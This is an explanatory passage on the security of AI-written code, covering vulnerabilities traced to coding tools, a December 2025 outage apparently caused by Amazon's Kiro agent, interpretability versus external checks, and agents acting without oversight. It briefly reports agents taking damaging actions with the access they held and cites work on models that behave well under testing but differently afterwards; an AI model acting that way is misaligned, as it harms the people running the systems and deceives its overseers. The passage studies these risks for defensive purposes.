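The security risk of AI-generated changes depends heavily on the type of change. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), 15.4% of 675 proposed changes related to security triggered at least one new Semgrep warning. In *The Quiet Contributions* (2026), 98.5% of AI-generated changes that nobody had commented on left the number of vulnerabilities the same. That figure would include any change that added one flaw and removed another.

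Programmers increasingly ask a second model to review code that a first model wrote. If both models rely on names or layout, the second may miss the first's mistakes. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models get worse at detecting vulnerabilities when the names, formatting or order of the code change. *Beyond True or False* (2026) finds that edits which leave the vulnerability intact lower a score for the quality of models' reasoning by 26.7%. Telling the model which kinds of weakness to look for cut this loss to 14.5%. A model can still be a useful reviewer, but its approval gives less assurance than running the program on a hostile input.

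### Incidents with a known cause

Researchers at Georgia Tech have tried to trace published vulnerabilities back to AI tools. They start with the change that fixed a vulnerability, search the code's history for the change that introduced it, and look for signs of an AI tool, such as a co-author label. *Bad Vibes*, from Georgia Tech, describes this method and reports 74 cases, of which 14 were critical and 25 high-risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* gives monthly counts of 6 in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March.

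A slightly later total from Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* is 78 cases among 46,831 published warnings. Only about 24% of the warnings had a traceable fix, and the 78 cases are roughly 0.7% of that group. The true share could be much higher because people can remove the labels, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the code AI wrote. The rise since January may partly reflect greater use of the tools and better labelling.

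A flaw in the program MyTube let a stranger become an administrator without logging in. The tracker links the flaw to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) describes two smaller cases involving Copilot. In a public project called hysteria2, Copilot introduced a risk that attackers could run their own commands, and a later change made with Copilot's help removed it. In librealsense, it introduced undefined variables that caused an error when the program ran. Tools can often detect such mistakes in static semantics before the program runs, so some harm happens because nobody uses existing checks.

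These histories show which tool wrote the faulty lines, but not whether the model followed a misleading name, copied a common pattern or wrongly predicted what the program would do. They support Miller and colleagues' claim insofar as they show that faulty generated code reaches real projects, but they don't show that this happened because people didn't know how the model completes code.

Coding agents also help repair security flaws. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) found direct signs that agents were involved in fixing 448 published vulnerabilities.

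Outages are harder to attribute. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro took down AWS Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one region. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, according to Tech Trenches' *The $6.3B Binance Hack Started With Familiar Mistakes*. Entrepreneur's opinion article *AI Wrote Your Code. Did Anyone Actually Check It?* links AI-generated code to a March 2026 failure at Amazon's shop that lost 120,000 orders. Amazon attributed its shop's outages to bypassed approvals and missing safeguards. A company may prefer to blame its procedures rather than its AI product, but both can be at fault, since better procedures might have contained the model's mistake.

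AI can be involved in an outage without having written the faulty code. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some of the outages in November 2026 happened because companies rushed to fix security flaws that AI had discovered, and some of the fixes caused system failures.

### Is it better to understand the model or check its code?

The argument for understanding the model is that tests cover only the situations their writers thought of. Someone who knew which cue a model relied on could predict where it would fail next. Gao and colleagues used their understanding of the list circuit in their sparse model to correctly predict that a stray bracket in a comment would cause a mistake.

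Writing about AI safety in general, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that behavioural tests may miss a model that behaves well during testing but differently afterwards, and that examining its internals might expose it. But they question whether current methods for doing this are adequate, and list false confidence from a partial or mistaken explanation among the risks. Yao, who worked with Miller on the CodeLlama study, also co-wrote this survey.

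The alternative is to protect users regardless of what happens inside the model. Because of the Python token library, for example, the same models wrote almost none of the insecure programs in Python that they wrote in Go. The library's designers didn't need to know anything about language models. Limits on what a program can access also reduce the damage from a mistake, whatever its cause.

Formal verification, a stronger method than testing, proves mathematically whether a program meets a stated requirement. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had used formal verification on more than 100 open-source software libraries. According to Sundararajan, in *Black October*, this exposed faults that had survived "trillions of test runs". But somebody still has to state the right requirement. A proof that `log_line` puts the time before the message would not rule out forged entries. To rule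 them out, the requirement would have to be that each call produces exactly one line.

The evidence for external checks is currently much stronger than the evidence for internal methods. Gao and colleagues successfully predicted a bracket error, but they did so in a sparse model rather than an ordinary one, and a parser catches such errors anyway. Internal methods are least developed for the security flaws that ordinary checks miss. They might be most useful for suggesting new tests. For example, if researchers found that a model recognises risky log entries only when a variable has a name like `user_input`, programmers could test it with other names, though this would still be an external check.

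### What changes when an agent runs its own code

A coding agent can run a program, read the error message and try again. This should eliminate most missing brackets and many type errors and failed tests before anyone sees the code, but not flaws that produce no error message. If an agent repaired the 6% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs that didn't work, and the repaired programs were insecure as often as the others, the share of programs that work but are insecure would rise from 28% to about 30%. Users would also no longer see the failures that might have made them cautious.

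An agent could also run security tests and fix the flaws they reveal, so the effect depends on which checks the agent has. *DualGauge* (2025) scores models and agents on function and security together. It uses a language model to judge whether a program withstood an attack. The judge sees what happened when the program ran, so it should be harder to mislead than a reviewer who sees only the code.

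Agents also act on their mistakes. A programmer who sees an unfamiliar package name may look it up first, but an agent with permission to install software might install it immediately. The agent could also search the registry first, which Churilov suggests might eliminate invented names, but the study didn't include agents. Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely ask for clarification and that some work for almost an hour without user input. Limits on what the agent can do are therefore more useful than checks that depend on a person watching each step.

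Researchers mostly advise checks of this kind. Georgia Tech's team recommends reviewing AI-generated code as thoroughly as a junior developer's, especially where it handles outside input or logins. Santos de Moura and colleagues want companies to publish security scores beside coding scores. They also want developers to repeat their security checks whenever they change models, because newer models can bring back old flaws or introduce different ones. For instance, when a task involved searching text, earlier models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek used a plain search, but the companies' newest flagship models used a more powerful kind that an attacker can exploit to exhaust the computer's resources. The researchers also advise putting secure functions in the prompt, because models tend to use what is there.

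Registries and employers can add safeguards that don't depend on each programmer being careful. PyPI already blocks certain names, but 41 of the invented names Churilov reported to it were still available to register. After the Kiro outage, Amazon began requiring a second person's review before anyone gets access to its live systems.
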